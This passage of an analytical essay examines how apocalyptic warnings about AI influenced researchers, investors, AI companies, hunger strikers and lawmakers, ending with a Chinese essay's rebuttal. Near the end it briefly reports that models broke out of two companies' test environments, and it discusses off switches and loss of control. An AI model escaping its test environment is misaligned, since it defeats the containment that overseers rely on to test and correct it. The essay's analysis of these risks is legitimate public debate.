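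Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the survey's 10 percent, although Nolan describes the two as close. Hubinger was talking about everybody dying within ten years. The survey question set no deadline and also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

There is less evidence from recent years. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The July 2026 letter has at least ten times as many names, but its signatories were self-selected, and they called for tools to slow development rather than estimating the risk of extinction. An anonymous survey inside one company could test Marks's claim that senior staff worry most.

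### Did the tone put researchers off?

There is some evidence that apocalyptic talk affected researchers. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, told *The New York Times* that technologists were offering almost religious visions, which resonated with the idea of the Rapture. Although the religious tone bothered him, he had convened a panel of researchers to consider such claims. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, but they recommended more research on how complex systems behave. The panel might have been just as sceptical if the claims had been made in plainer terms, since the machines of 2009 could do so little.

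Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and resources. People may have dismissed the subject because of how it sounded, or they may have been busy and ignored it as they do most subjects outside their own.

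Fear of sounding foolish may affect what people say more than what they think. Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" and choose their words in the press to sound sensible. The number of colleagues who publicly agreed with him after he spoke out gives this some support. He avoids the usual apocalyptic vocabulary himself, and told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". Hubinger's sentence about killing all humans is alarming but contains no religious language.

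There is better evidence that warnings drew people into AI, because those people have described it. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became an early investor. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who began to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. So Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, helped three of the leading laboratories get started. These people had read or heard long arguments about superintelligence, some of which were hopeful, so it's impossible to say how much the apocalyptic tone influenced them.

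Researchers who resign with a warning often stay in AI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the same month amid disputes about safety and founded another company to build superintelligence. But Coxon left the field and urged other researchers to ask whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

### What the companies gain

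Several critics think apocalyptic language serves AI companies. James O'Sullivan (*Noema*, December 2025) and Geoff Shullenberger (*The Washington Post*, August 2026) argue that it gives the companies authority and makes their project seem inevitable. Liz Bucar, a scholar of religion, takes a similar view. A public that believes a godlike machine is inevitable may well defer to the only people who claim to understand it.

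Apocalyptic talk does seem to give the people building AI more authority. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, treated them as experts when he defended his plan to pause AI development by saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity. But he cited them to argue for a ban on superintelligence, so this authority isn't always useful to their employers. Godlike language can also embarrass a company. In November, rival AI leaders objected to what they took to be Anthropic's vision of the future. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

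The evidence on inevitability is more mixed. Anthropic's case for building dangerous machines depends on the assumption that somebody less careful would otherwise build them first, and Coxon's posts suggest that many researchers reason this way. However, Pachocki, Amodei and the people who signed the July letter all asked for slower development, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the pace was fixed.

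Axios reports that Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he has himself signed a warning about extinction. The investor Gavin Baker has made almost the opposite complaint, blaming Anthropic's Dario Amodei for turning the public against AI and so making business harder for the whole industry (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Both could be right if the warnings impress corporate customers but frighten voters. Amodei replied that people distrust AI companies mainly because the companies haven't delivered the benefits they promised, such as curing cancer.

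The warnings clearly didn't frighten investors away from Anthropic, but the company's finances don't show whether the warnings attracted any. On 19 November, ten weeks after Hubinger's reply, it sold about 81 billion dollars' worth of shares in the largest public offering on record. Those investors also had its programming tools to consider. Its revenue was running at 47 billion dollars a year in May and 65 billion in August, and reports attributed this partly to demand for the tools.

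David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, applies Andreessen's charge to Anthropic, which he thinks seeks protection through strict rules that only it could easily follow. This charge is easier to check than one about motives, because anyone can read the proposals. Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Such rules would mostly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

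In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. Nolan thinks that growing concern among employees was part of the reason. When OpenAI explained its new safety controls, it cited the attack and the hacking ability of Astra, which it had not yet released. The attack had also helped to alarm the employees, so it probably contributed more to the pause than apocalyptic talk did.

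### Hunger strikes and the duty to warn

The Chilean sociologist Aldo Mascareño argues more broadly that apocalyptic talk turns present decisions into moral ones and makes action seem legitimate. On this view, choosing an employer becomes a question of right and wrong, and drastic measures seem reasonable.

Two men who held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices in September 2025 said they were acting because they feared a catastrophe. Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop its work on advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi began a strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London and stopped after about a week for health reasons. He wanted the head of DeepMind to promise to stop releasing more powerful models if other companies did the same. Neither company agreed. The men's statements are good evidence that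 their fear affected what they did, but there is no comparable evidence that the strikes changed what either company did.

Many people in Anthropic's office also believed that AI might kill everyone, and they had concluded that they should build it before somebody worse did. Mascareño's account fits them too. It helps explain why a striker outside and a researcher inside can both feel justified, but it can't predict whether a new warning will lead someone to strike or to build AI.

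People who work on AI safety reply to all these accounts that, if the danger is real, they owe the public a plain warning, whatever its effect on share prices. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10 percent chance of collapsing shouldn't keep quiet because the news might make bridge-builders look important. This argument is a good defence of Hubinger's reply to Coxon, but a weaker one of Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of AI development to summoning a demon, because Musk told people to be afraid without saying what might happen. People who warn the public presumably also have a duty to give their reasons, which is hard to do in a post on X.

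### Speeches, bills and declarations

The extinction statement that Altman signed in May 2023 came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. Two weeks later António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, called the alarm bells about AI "deafening" and noted that the developers were ringing them loudest. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence in a speech to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change.

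The statement certainly influenced what politicians said, but its influence on the law is much harder to establish. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement. The final version places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and talk of extinction may have encouraged this. But ChatGPT had also appeared after the proposal, and legislators would have needed to deal with it anyway.

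The same difficulty arises with Coxon's resignation. Sanders announced afterwards that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but according to paddo he was already drafting it. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, which was easy to propose. The politicians who had restricted the industry were the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, who moved to pause or limit new data centres during the summer, before Coxon resigned. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about 130 billion dollars, in the first three months of the year. Apocalyptic talk is not the only possible cause, since electricity prices worried 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites.

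Two international appeals followed in November. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On the 23rd, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His remarks in 2023 show that he had listened to the developers' warnings, but that summer's attacks on real computer systems gave governments a separate reason to act. Any effect the September statements had on the Paris Call was not enough to secure a deadline.

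In China, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", replies to Pachocki's warnings on cultural grounds. It traces his fears to original sin and the Last Judgement, and contrasts them with a story from the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist book. In the story, a craftsman shows a king a mechanical man so lifelike that it flirts with the ladies of the court. The king is furious, so the craftsman takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. The essay concludes that fear of technology is one civilisation's habit of storytelling rather than a law of physics.

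The story weakens the essay's argument, because the king calmed down once he could see how the thing was made, whereas Pachocki complains that researchers can look at every number inside a model and still not understand it. The author replies that people choose the data and training method and have an off switch, so they may still be able to control a machine they can't interpret. That reply is less reassuring because models broke out of two companies' test environments that summer.

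The author also argues, without relying on religion, that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards would lock in the American lead by law. Sacks opposes an American regulator because he expects China to reject the same constraints and pull ahead. Pachocki wants international coordination, which would probably require persuading both people who think like the author and people who think like Sacks.
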